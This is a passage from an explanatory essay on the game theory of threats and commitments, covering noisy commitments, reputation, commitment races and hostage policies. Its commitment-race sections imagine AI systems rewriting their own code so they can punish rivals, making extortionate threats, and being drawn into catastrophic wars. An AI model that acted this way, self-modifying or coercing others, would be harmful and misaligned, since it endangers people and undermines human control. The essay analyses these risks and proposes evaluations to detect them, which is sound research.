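If an owner has irrevocably told her agent to ignore everything except threats to the building, she can't give it a surrogate goal later. DiGiovanni thinks AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule out these improvements by mistake.

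For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a safety measure. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any humans.

The order in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal and sets its demands could also matter. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. It lacks this reason if it sets its demands first, knowing that a successor with a surrogate goal will face the threats. If the other side insists on foreknowledge independence, a surrogate goal adopted after the demands may not persuade it.

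DiGiovanni's agenda includes tests of whether current models make mistakes of this kind. Some would check whether a model recommends commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, overlooks a clearly advisable one, or misunderstands the concept even after reading a definition. Others would look for overconfidence about disputed questions and for high-stakes decisions made without first gathering relevant information. He plans to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate to other agents. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a workflow for these tests and what he would count as an unambiguous failure.

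The work is at an early stage. By mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make such commitments, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The group was also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, but said it had very few people to do the work. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with substantial background material. He also thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that evidence from today's models may not apply to later ones. Training models to avoid these failures could have harmful side effects, which is one reason he wants to target narrow mistakes and leave models' general approach to bargaining alone.

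## When a commitment is seen imperfectly

An extortionist rarely knows the warehouse owner's policy for certain, but he usually has some evidence, such as gossip about her or an account of how she treated the last extortionist. This evidence can be wrong, and theorists disagree about how much a commitment protects her when it is.

### Taking the evidence at face value

Suppose the owner commits to a policy and the extortionist gets a reading of it that is wrong with probability *e*. He believes the reading, so he threatens her if it indicates that she would pay and otherwise leaves her alone. If she refuses threats, he threatens her only when he misreads her, so she can expect -10*e*. If she pays, he threatens her unless he misreads her, and she can expect -6(1 − *e*). Refusing is better when

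10*e* < 6(1 − *e*), or *e* < 0.375.

| Error rate | Owner refuses | Owner pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | -0.1 | -5.94 |
| 10% | -1 | -5.4 |
| 37.5% | -3.75 | -3.75 |
| 50% | -5 | -3 |

Commitment therefore works here even with a lot of noise, but it would work only with much less noise if the harm were far larger than the payment, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case.

But a careful extortionist would also consider how common refusers are. With a 10% error rate, if more than about 95% of owners refuse, even an owner who looks like a payer is more than two-thirds likely to be a refuser, so he should leave her alone. If fewer than about 18% refuse, he should threaten even those who look like refusers. He does best by acting on the reading only when the share of refusers is between these two figures.

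### Bagwell's argument

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, took this reasoning to its limit and concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. We can think of the players as two firms choosing how much to produce, with the leader's payoff first:

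| | Follower cuts back | Follower produces normally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader floods the market | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces normally | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more by producing normally, whatever the follower does. But if the follower can see the leader's choice before responding, the leader should flood the market, because the follower will then cut back and the leader will get 5 instead of 4.

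Now suppose the follower's information is right only 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will flood the market, it will treat any report of normal production as an error and cut back anyway. The leader could then produce normally and get 6, so flooding the market for certain can't be an equilibrium.

If the follower is certain that the leader will produce normally, it will dismiss any report of flooding and produce normally too. The leader then gains nothing by flooding the market, so both firms producing normally is an equilibrium, with the same payoffs as if they had chosen at the same time. This holds even if the reports are right 99.99% of the time.

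In the threat game, both of the original equilibria survive noise for the same reason:

- **The owner refuses and the extortionist makes no threat.** He is certain that she refuses, so if a reading indicates that she would pay, he assumes it is wrong. She gets 0 and couldn't do better by changing her policy.
- **The owner pays and the extortionist threatens her.** He is certain that she pays, so he ignores any reading that she would refuse. If she did commit to refusing, he would threaten her anyway and she would get -10 instead of -6.

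If the extortionist could observe the owner's commitment perfectly, she could rule out the second equilibrium by committing first. When the observation is noisy, her commitment protects her only if the extortionist already thought she might make it.

Noise does less damage here than in Bagwell's example, where the leader can always gain by secretly abandoning its commitment. An owner whom nobody threatens gets 0 whether she is a refuser or a payer, so she gains nothing by secretly switching.

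### The reply from mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring randomised strategies. When the noise is small, his game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader does almost as well as with perfect observation.

With 1% noise, the leader floods the market 99% of the time. A report of normal production is then equally likely to be true or false, because the leader produces normally about as often as the information is wrong. The follower is therefore willing to randomise after such a report, and cuts back 49% of the time. It always cuts back after a report of flooding. These responses make the leader indifferent between flooding and producing normally, with an expected payoff of about 4.99. According to Turocy, an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the information is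 right at least three-quarters of the time.

The game has a third equilibrium in which the leader floods the market only 1% of the time and expects about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore also had to justify expecting the favourable equilibrium, and they showed that a theory for choosing among equilibria selects it. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, called this way of choosing "unusual". In the equilibrium without commitment, each player would lose by switching, but in the mixed equilibrium the players are indifferent between the actions they randomise over, so they have no incentive to randomise in the right proportions.

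Randomising also matters in the threat game if the owner can't rule out stray threats. Suppose readings are wrong 10% of the time and 2% of extortionists threaten everyone without looking. If the other 98% never threatened her, the owner would do better to pay, because refusing a stray threat costs her 10 and paying costs her 6. So she can no longer refuse for certain in equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which she commits to refusing with a probability of about 95% and to paying otherwise. Owners who look like refusers receive threats 2% of the time, and those who look like payers receive them 3.8% of the time. This difference makes the two policies equally good, and either costs her only about 0.22 on average. The equilibrium in which she always pays and gets -6 still exists.

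Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to games with several leaders and followers. They found that with slight noise, at least one of the original equilibrium outcomes always remains approximately the same, unless the payoffs have special features such as ties.

### Paying to look

An extortionist may have to spend money to learn the owner's exact policy. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. A follower who is certain what the leader has done won't pay to check, and if nobody checks, the leader has no reason to commit. Similarly, an extortionist who is certain that the owner pays won't spend money to check, so the owner gains nothing by becoming a refuser.

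This result also depends on its assumptions. The same article finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also regain its value with rational players if the second player can choose how precise a reading of the first player's move to buy. The contests he studies then have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

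### How people respond to noisy commitments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game much like his example. The first mover wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it in an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips then decided whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The second mover knew the error rate but saw only the outside of the envelope before responding. After each round, everyone learned the true choices and moved on to a new partner.

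| Error rate | Rounds | First movers who committed, first round | First movers who committed, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round with 10% noise, when most first movers didn't commit. It failed once the players had experience. Second movers mostly took the envelope at face value: when it indicated a commitment, they resisted in only 16 of 212 cases. First movers learned this and committed more often. (With no noise, commitment didn't become more common, and Huck and Müller think some players simply got bored.)

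First movers' behaviour in the final rounds was consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. This is weak evidence that the players had learned to randomise as it requires, because by then very few envelopes indicated that the first mover hadn't committed. The results fit the simple extortionist who believes his reading at least as well as they fit the equilibrium. They are encouraging for the owner, but the students had several rounds to learn how others responded, and an extortionist may observe her only once.

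### Unclear demands

Noise can also hide a demand from the responder. In Wolitzky's model, the responder sees only an imperfect signal of the claimant's demand. The surplus is 1, and both sides get nothing if they fight. The claimant can demand more than the whole surplus, in which case accepting would leave the responder worse off than fighting.

The responder can't accept after every signal, because the claimant would then ask for more than 1. In the best equilibrium for the two players, the claimant asks for exactly 1, and the responder accepts only if the signal is below some cutoff. The responder is willing to do this because accepting and fighting both give it 0. Some fights are inevitable, because a claim of 1 sometimes produces a signal above the cutoff. The claimant would ask for slightly less to avoid a fight, but it can't credibly tell the responder that it has done so.

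If the error in the signal follows a normal distribution, Wolitzky's condition for the cutoff implies these probabilities of conflict:

| Typical error (standard deviation, as a share of the surplus) | Probability of conflict |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 62% |

As the signal becomes perfect, conflict disappears and the claimant takes everything. This differs from Bagwell's result, in which a first mover loses its advantage however small the noise. Wolitzky attributes the difference to the responder being indifferent between replies, whereas Bagwell assumed that the second mover always has a single best reply. Bagwell's logic still produces another equilibrium, in which the claimant asks for too much and the responder always fights.

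The responder gains nothing from clearer signals in this model, because the claimant takes the whole benefit of avoiding conflict. If the game is repeated and both sides see the same signal, the responder can get a share of that benefit by fighting whenever the signal crosses the cutoff, even though accepting would be better for it in that round. It fights each time because failing to do so even once may lead to permanent conflict.

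When two sides take turns making claims, a side does better if its opponent sees its claims clearly and it sees its opponent's claims poorly. Wolitzky gives the example of a firm with skilled lawyers, who write clear contracts, and a chief executive too busy to pay much attention to counteroffers.

### Doubts that deter

Uncertainty about the owner can also protect her. Suppose a series of extortionists approach her one at a time, each knowing how she responded to the earlier ones. If everyone knows that she would rather pay than lose a building, she will pay the last extortionist, because there is nobody left to deter. Refusing the second-to-last therefore can't deter the last, so she pays him as well, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, conflicts with the intuition that refusing the first might discourage the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten called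 this the "chain-store paradox", after a version in which a chain faces a new competitor in each town.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the paradox disappears if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. Their model fits the threat game once we rescale the payoffs. A competitor gets 0 by staying out, *b* if it enters and the chain gives way, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain fights. Dividing the extortionist's payoffs by 6 gives 0, 2/3 and −1/3, so *b* is 2/3, which is also the refusal rate at which the extortionist breaks even. The model also requires that the owner gain more by escaping a threat than she loses by refusing one instead of giving in. Here she gains 6 and loses 4.

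Let *p* be the probability that the owner is a committed refuser, who never pays. Otherwise she is flexible and refuses only if it helps her later. When only one extortionist is left, a flexible owner pays him, so he stays away only if *p* is above 2/3.

With two left, suppose *p* is 0.5 and the first one threatens her. If a flexible owner always refused, refusing would reveal nothing about her, and the last extortionist would still threaten her. If she always paid, a refusal would prove that she was committed, so she would want to refuse. In equilibrium she refuses half the time. Someone who sees a refusal then puts the chance that she is committed at

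0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3,

which is just enough to make the last extortionist indifferent about threatening her. But the first extortionist now faces a 75% chance of refusal, counting both kinds of owner. This is above the break-even rate, so he stays away, although there is only a 50% chance that she is committed.

In general, when *n* extortionists are still to come, including the one now deciding, he stays away if *p* is above (2/3)*ⁿ*:

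| Extortionists still to come | Required probability that the owner is a committed refuser |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

The protection wears off near the end of the series. If *p* is 2% and the series has ten extortionists, the first stays away, but the second makes a threat because it would take a probability of 2.6% to deter him. In a series of 100, the first 91 stay away. A flexible owner then expects to lose 54 to the last nine, compared with 600 in total if everyone knew she was flexible.

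These figures assume that every extortionist knows how many are still to come, observes how the owner responded to earlier threats, and starts from the same *p*. Once she pays, everyone treats her as flexible from then on. The model does not cover an owner who pays in secret or whose refusals nobody hears about.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches similar results without supposing that anyone might enjoy fighting. In its model, competitors think there is a small chance that the established firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. They can then use the firm's past behaviour to help predict its future behaviour, which they couldn't do if they were certain that the firm calculated afresh each time. A reputation is worth more to a firm that expects many future challenges and cares more about later profits.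 As competitors become nearly certain that the firm calculates afresh, the probability that it fights falls towards zero, but the deterrent effect does not disappear.

### Where the committed refusers come from

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a firm might be committed to fighting competitors that enter its market because it had bound itself earlier, for example through its managers' contracts. Adolph and Wolfstetter asked whether a rational firm would choose to bind itself. In their model, the firm had a small chance of being able to do so, and competitors saw its chosen plan with a small error. Reputation then deterred no competitors from entering, and the firm never fought.

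Their reasoning also applies to the owner. Suppose an owner with access to a device plans to refuse some threats, and consider the last of these. A flexible owner would pay at that point, because refusing would no longer deter anyone. Until then, the flexible owner would have announced the same plan and behaved in the same way as the committed owner, so the extortionist has learned nothing about which kind he is facing. He still thinks she is probably flexible, and he threatens her. The committed owner therefore loses 4 by refusing instead of paying and gains nothing later, so she would leave this refusal out of her plan. The same argument then applies to the refusal before it, and so on until none are left in the plan.

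Kreps and Wilson avoid this problem because their committed fighters never choose to be committed. Similarly, an owner can benefit from others who refuse out of temperament or principle, if extortionists can't tell her apart from them. This fits Schelling's remark that sincere obstinacy can work better than pretended obstinacy. However, Adolph and Wolfstetter didn't let the firm commit to a random plan, and they acknowledged that doing so might restore the value of commitment, as it does in Bagwell's game.

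### When both sides have a reputation

An extortionist who can return many times also has a reputation. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single competitor that can enter a market repeatedly, when neither firm is sure of the other's payoffs. The result resembles Chicken. Each firm keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if both are almost certain at the start that they will lose money while they fight. Milgrom and Roberts thought this closely matched the price wars between the coffee brands Folger's and Maxwell House in the eastern United States.

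Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) analysed the same kind of contest in bargaining. Suppose two sides are dividing 10, and each demands 7, leaving 3 for the other. Each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, meaning that it will never accept less than 7. A deal loses about 10% of its value with each month of delay.

A flexible bargainer can concede now and get 3, or wait in the hope of getting 7. It loses about 0.3 for each month it waits, and gains 4 if the other side concedes first. It is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other side has about a 7.5% chance (0.3/4) of conceding each month. In equilibrium, both sides concede at this rate. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, and after about 40 months only obstinate bargainers are left. A flexible bargainer gets 3 on average, the same as if it had conceded on the first day.

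A small difference in reputation greatly changes this result. If one side has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the other still has a 5% chance, the second side concedes immediately half the time. This raises the first side's expected payoff, if it is flexible, from 3 to 5, while the second side's stays at 3.

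## When each side must guess the other's policy

An extortionist who has heard nothing about the warehouse owner must rely on what he expects of owners in general. The owner may have to choose her policy in the same way, before she has heard of him. If both commit at that stage, neither commitment can influence the other, and they learn whether their commitments are compatible only when it is too late to change them.

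### The commitment races problem

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what pushes agents into having to guess each other's policies. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to, so the two can end up with incompatible commitments.

Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described agents that choose purely by expected consequences, ignoring how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the target to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Reputation usually limits this problem, since even a coward won't give in if it expects that to attract more bullies. Kokotajlo was worried about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little,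 for this to help.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Schelling uses "before" the same way in his advice about showing obstinacy. An agent can therefore move first without having done anything yet. If B works out today that A will commit to aggression next year, B yields, because that is its best reply.

The earlier agents commit, the less they know when they do. Kokotajlo compared the timing of commitments to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to grab the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Both do well if they keep passing for a while, but each does better by grabbing just before the other would. By backward induction, the first player therefore grabs at once. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than its rivals.

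Commitments can collide even when they are meant as self-defence. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

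One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight damaging battles over them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system might bind itself by altering its code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that some systems would have less to fear from retaliation. He also recalled that a few years earlier he had resolved to be updateless from then on, and said he was glad he had been unable to bind himself. He wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but by September 2020 he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

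### A race in Chicken

Suppose each player in Chicken can either commit to aggression immediately, without knowing what the other has done, or wait. A player who waits learns whether the rival has committed, and yields if so. If both wait, they settle on 4 each, either by both yielding or by tossing a coin to decide who yields.

Let *r* be the probability that the rival commits blindly. On average, a player gets 6 − 16*r* from committing blindly and 4 − 2*r* from waiting, the same payoffs as from aggression and yielding in the original game. Committing blindly is therefore better when *r* is below 1/7.

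| Estimate of *r* | Expected payoff from committing blindly | Expected payoff from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.84 | 3.98 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 1/7 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 3.4 |

If each player estimates *r* at 5%, both commit and both get -10. Each reasons correctly from its estimate, but the estimate is wrong because the other player has made the same one.

Most of the danger comes from misjudging how likely the other player is to commit. Players who know this probability do much better. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 1/7, and they crash about 2% of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 3.71, only slightly less than the 4 they would get if both were sure to wait.

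A worse crash makes players who estimate *r* accurately more careful, but it does more harm to those who estimate it badly. If a crash gave each player -96, a player would do better by committing only when *r* was below 2%, and each player's expected payoff in the equilibrium would be 3.96. But two players who both estimated *r* at 1% would still commit, and each would get -96.

### Why thinking about a rival can hurt

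A player could also find out whether the rival has committed to aggression, and commit only if it hasn't. If the rival's choice doesn't depend on this plan, the player averages 6 − 4*r*, which is at least as good as committing blindly or waiting, whatever *r* is. But a rival that predicts the plan will commit at once, because it knows the player will then yield and end up with 2.

The player can make this mistake just by thinking, like the owner who deduces that the extortionist has already hired his accomplice. Once the player concludes that the rival has almost certainly committed, its best reply is to yield. If the player had stopped thinking while its estimate of *r* was still 5%, it would have committed, and a rival that worked this out would have yielded.

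Soto imagined an agent that notices this danger partway through its deliberations. It has only a vague idea of what its rival will do, and it realises that if it keeps thinking, it might learn something it would rather not know. So it immediately commits to aggression, hoping that the rival will find out and back down.

A blind commitment gains nothing against a rival that cannot see or predict it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested a form of strategic ignorance in which a driver could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself rather like a commitment, because the driver will then act on its prior whatever the other driver does. If both drivers wear blindfolds, each must still guess what the other will do.

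### Threateners who commit regardless

Suppose a share *k* of extortionists in the threat game have committed to threatening every owner, whatever her policy. The others read each owner's policy correctly and threaten only those who would pay. An owner then expects -10*k* from refusing and -6 from paying, so refusing is better when *k* is below 0.6, as with the arsonists who burn the buildings of all who refuse.

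An extortionist who must commit without knowing the owner's policy threatens if he thinks that fewer than two-thirds of owners refuse. Suppose he estimates 40%, so he expects to gain 1.6 from threatening. The owner estimates *k* at 30%, so she expects -3 from refusing and -6 from paying. Neither estimate is absurd, but he threatens and she refuses, so he gets -2 and she gets -10.

The extortionist would usually do better to read the owner's policy first, if he could. He would still get 4 from every owner who pays, and he would avoid the loss of 2 when an owner refuses. Committing blindly can be better only if some owners would pay an extortionist who had committed blindly but refuse one who had read their policy first. Let *m* be the share of such owners. Compared with reading first, committing blindly gains him 4 from each of them and loses him 2 on each owner who refuses everyone. It is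 therefore better if *m* is more than half the share of owners who refuse everyone.

Owners can have a good reason to pay only the blind threateners. A comment in the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such threateners to boulders. If getting out of a boulder's way has no effect on how many boulders come, updateless and functional decision theory both recommend doing so.

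Paying extortionists who threaten everyone, whatever the victim's policy, gives other extortionists a reason to become like them. Suppose 10% of extortionists threaten everyone by nature, and the owner can recognise them. Refusing everyone costs her 1 on average. Paying only those who threaten everyone by nature costs her 0.6 if their share stays at 10%. But if others copy them and their share rises above about 17%, she would have done better to refuse everyone from the start.

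### Would a rational agent threaten a refuser?

Yudkowsky has argued that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed. His rule of refusing in proportion to a demand's unfairness makes an unfair demand unprofitable however early the rival commits to it. In the threat game, the same reasoning implies that no rational agent commits to threatening an agent it knows will refuse.

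DiGiovanni (2023) replies in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that the threatener may not have known the target would refuse. The extortionist who thought that 40% of owners refuse had a sound reason to commit. When he meets a refuser, his threat fails, but that doesn't mean he was irrational to make it.

A target that commits to a fair policy in the hope that its rivals will adapt to it may be disappointed. The target has refused to adapt to their policies because doing so would let them exploit it, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that they won't reason in the same way. If the target's commitment to refusing high demands could persuade a rival to ask for less, the rival's commitment to making them could equally persuade the target to accept less.

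Soto made a similar argument to Yudkowsky. He imagined a rival that checks which division a player considers fair and punishes the player more the further that division is from the rival's own standard. The player's best reply would be to adopt the rival's standard. Soto couldn't see why a player should expect its rivals to adapt to its penalties when they could expect it to adapt to theirs.

Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents would bargain in a way that gave nobody a reason to try to outwit them. Soto accepted that they could do this but asked why most of them would. A rule against rewarding attempts to outwit others is itself a standard of fairness, and not everyone has to share it. Yudkowsky also acknowledged a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution would need, without claiming to have one.

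Yudkowsky compared the problem to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where he suspected that rational agents could find something better than mutual defection. DiGiovanni thinks bargaining is harder. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can agree to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and conditional commitments can get them there, but in Chicken each player prefers a different efficient outcome. More capable agents should be better at removing obstacles they all want gone, but that ability may not help when the obstacle is another agent that wants something else.

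### Whether capable agents would converge

An agent that chose a fair policy could infer that its rivals had chosen one too if all capable agents followed the same bargaining procedure, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents that accept the same decision theory can still model a problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. They may also have to bargain before they are very capable, especially if a race pushes them to commit early.

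Capable reasoners can be expected to settle on the best method for many problems, but in bargaining the best method depends on whom an agent bargains with. An agent will have learned to commit in Chicken if 5% of its past rivals committed blindly, but to wait if 30% did. Two agents from different populations, each with few blind committers, would both have learned to commit, so they would crash when they met.

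Updateless choice doesn't solve this problem. DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness can free an agent from a commitment it made only because it had overlooked a possibility. But two updateless agents will each avoid making their demands depend on the other's. They are then playing Chicken simultaneously, each guided by its own prior, and those priors may not match.

Soto worried that an agent's behaviour may depend on what it happened to believe when it fixed its prior. An agent that fixes its prior after thinking about commitment races for three seconds will have missed a great deal. Waiting longer helps, but the agent may never know enough, because rivals that understand more game theory are also harder to predict. A new AI system that believed most others were simulating it and making best replies to it would want to be stubborn, and Soto saw no reason to assume such beliefs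 would be rare. He thought it less likely than not that superintelligent systems would easily coordinate on efficient outcomes without falling into commitment races.

Selection might remove the most reckless agents. Soto compared them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth by staking everything on favourable bets, and who usually go broke. If a crash eliminates a player and 5% of rivals commit blindly, a player who always commits blindly has a 36% chance of surviving 20 encounters. But players who always give way can lose most of their resources to exploitation, so Soto was unsure which kind would last longer.

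Selection for fair behaviour may also stop working when nobody can see it. According to DiGiovanni, an agent benefits when others see that it has a policy that leads them to treat it better. An agent that has benefited from visible commitments to fairness doesn't get the same benefit from a rival that commits without looking at the agent's policy.

Despite these doubts, DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. He thinks extreme demands won't be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he doesn't think anyone can be very confident about this, since some AI systems might have unusual values and mind conflict less than humans do.

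### Rivals with defences

Kokotajlo later argued, more hopefully, that few agents start out as the bullies and cowards of his essay. Evolution, culture or learning will probably have given agents some defences against exploitation, and the more common these defences are, the less an agent gains by committing to exploit others.

In Chicken, a small share of defended players is enough to remove the advantage of committing blindly. Suppose a share *d* of rivals are defended, meaning that they wait but refuse to yield to anyone who has committed blindly. If a share *r* of rivals commit blindly, doing the same gives 6 − 16(*r* + *d*), while waiting still gives 4 − 2*r*. When no rivals commit blindly, the advantage disappears once one rival in eight is defended. When 5% commit blindly, it disappears once about 8% are defended. In the threat game, two-thirds of owners would have to refuse, because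 a failed threat hurts the extortionist much less than a crash hurts a driver.

These defences protect everyone, but only the defended players bear the losses, getting -10 instead of 2 when they meet a blind committer. If rivals can't tell who is defended, each player would prefer to let others do the resisting. Players who always made best replies would therefore not provide this protection. It has to come from players who resist out of temperament or principle, as in Kreps and Wilson's model of reputation.

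DiGiovanni replied that exploiters could adopt equally rigid rules against compromise. Kokotajlo agreed that a defended agent might suffer badly if enough of its rivals had already committed to harming anyone who resisted. Still, he thought humans cooperate fairly well and expected AI systems to do better. He suggested that AI systems could reduce the risk by finding good bargaining strategies before thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to.

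### Thinking first without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, makes a similar suggestion for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it reads its rival's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too elaborate for the rival to predict. Until then, it can keep thinking about what to demand, as long as it doesn't simulate the rival.

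In the essay's main example, two agents divide a pie by committing to demands without seeing each other's. If each demands 49%, both demands can be met. If each demands 51%, they follow a rule that limits the damage. Each agent destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty lowers the other agent's share and so raises the penalty that agent imposes, but the increases get smaller, and each agent ends up with 47%.

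More generally, suppose two agents follow this rule and demand *a*% and *b*%, with a total above 100%. As long as the result isn't negative for either of them, the first agent ends up with

200 − *a* − 2*b*

per cent of the pie. Each extra point that an agent demands therefore costs it one point and costs its rival two.

| Each agent demands | Each agent receives |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
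| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 66.7% | 0% |

The extra half-point penalties are meant to deter greed. If agents destroyed only the excess above 49%, a greedy agent could demand 70% without risk. It would get 70% against a rival that asked for 30%, and still get 49% against one that asked for 51%.

The rule works well for small disagreements but not for large ones, since two demands for 60% destroy three-fifths of the pie. The essay predicts that superintelligent agents would avoid large overlaps by understanding each other's biases. This prediction assumes much of the convergence that DiGiovanni and Soto doubt. It also requires each agent to predict its rival well enough to choose a compatible demand, but not so well that the rival's commitment influences it.

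The day after the essay appeared, its author was less confident and put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it.

Three days later, the author described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to yield to any rival that bound itself to an ultimatum before realising that the agent would make this exception. Adding it seems sensible, because it avoids a clash with such rivals and can't encourage them, since they didn't know about it. But if agents do add it, a rival can win by binding itself early without thinking about how others will respond, and the race to commit first starts again. The author still thought the graded penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

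One commenter defended refusing even these ultimatums, arguing that refusal punishes the earlier decision to make oneself immovable. If many unfair bargainers tried to hide that decision, others would become suspicious of all ultimatums and refuse them. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was less certain that they would. This works only if a refusal influences rivals that may be too simple to predict the agent in detail. The author suggested this might be possible if the agent's decisions were built from simpler procedures that such rivals could imagine.

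### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Much of the dispute depends on quantities that researchers could measure. In Chicken, they could ask separately developed agents how often they expect unfamiliar rivals to commit blindly, and compare the answers with how often those rivals do. If most agents guessed 5% but then committed blindly themselves, Kokotajlo's worry would be justified. If their estimates were accurate, commitment races would do little damage, even though the incentive to commit early remained.

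A test of convergence would need a harder problem than dividing money, where an even split is the obvious answer, as it was in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment. The choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, discussed earlier, has no answer as obvious. If agents with different training and past rivals still made compatible demands there, this would support Yudkowsky, whereas compatible demands only among agents with similar histories would support DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni notes that people who have studied decision theory closely still disagree about it, which is some evidence against convergence.

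Researchers could also vary how long agents think before committing. If agents made more compatible demands after thinking for longer, commitment races would look like a problem for immature agents. If their demands stayed just as far apart, or they committed more aggressively, Soto's account would be more plausible. Agents allowed to study their rivals should be tested separately from agents that only think about their own demands, because the 2025 solution requires agents to think about their own demands without studying their rivals.

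A useful experiment for the threat game would increase the share of targets that refuse and test whether fewer threateners commit blindly. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, fewer would, as long as the threateners know about the change. The first encounters would be the most informative, because threateners who stop only after several failed threats have learned from experience, and in a commitment race the first clash may already be a disaster.

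## Evidence from ransom and hostage policies

Some governments have said for decades that they won't pay kidnappers, and their experience is the closest thing to a field test of refusing threats. Announcing a refusal could reduce the number of people kidnappers seize, and it could also change what happens to those they still seize. A policy may improve one of these outcomes and worsen the other.

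### When a no-negotiation pledge deters

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modelled a government that decides how much to spend on security and whether to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), the pledge deters in their model only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- Neither side lacks information about the other.
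- The terrorists gain nothing unless the government concedes.
- The government spends enough on security to stop them seizing hostages.

The article considers all four doubtful in practice.

In the threat game, a group gains 4 from a concession and loses 2 from a refusal, so it breaks even when two-thirds of its threats are refused. Security and publicity both change this result. If half of the group's attempts to seize hostages fail, and it also loses 2 from each failure, it breaks even at a refusal rate of one-third. Better security therefore makes up for a less reliable pledge to refuse. But if every attempt succeeds and the publicity is worth 3 to the group, it gains 1 even when the government refuses, so no pledge will deter it.

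The government may also abandon its pledge once the group holds hostages. Suppose it rates the harm from conceding at 10, mostly because conceding would encourage later kidnappings, and the loss of each hostage at 6. It will keep its pledge if the group takes one hostage but break it if the group takes two, so a group that understands this will take two. *Terrorism and game theory* mentions a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment as ways to restrain the government. These are commitments in Schelling's sense, and few governments have made them.

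### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

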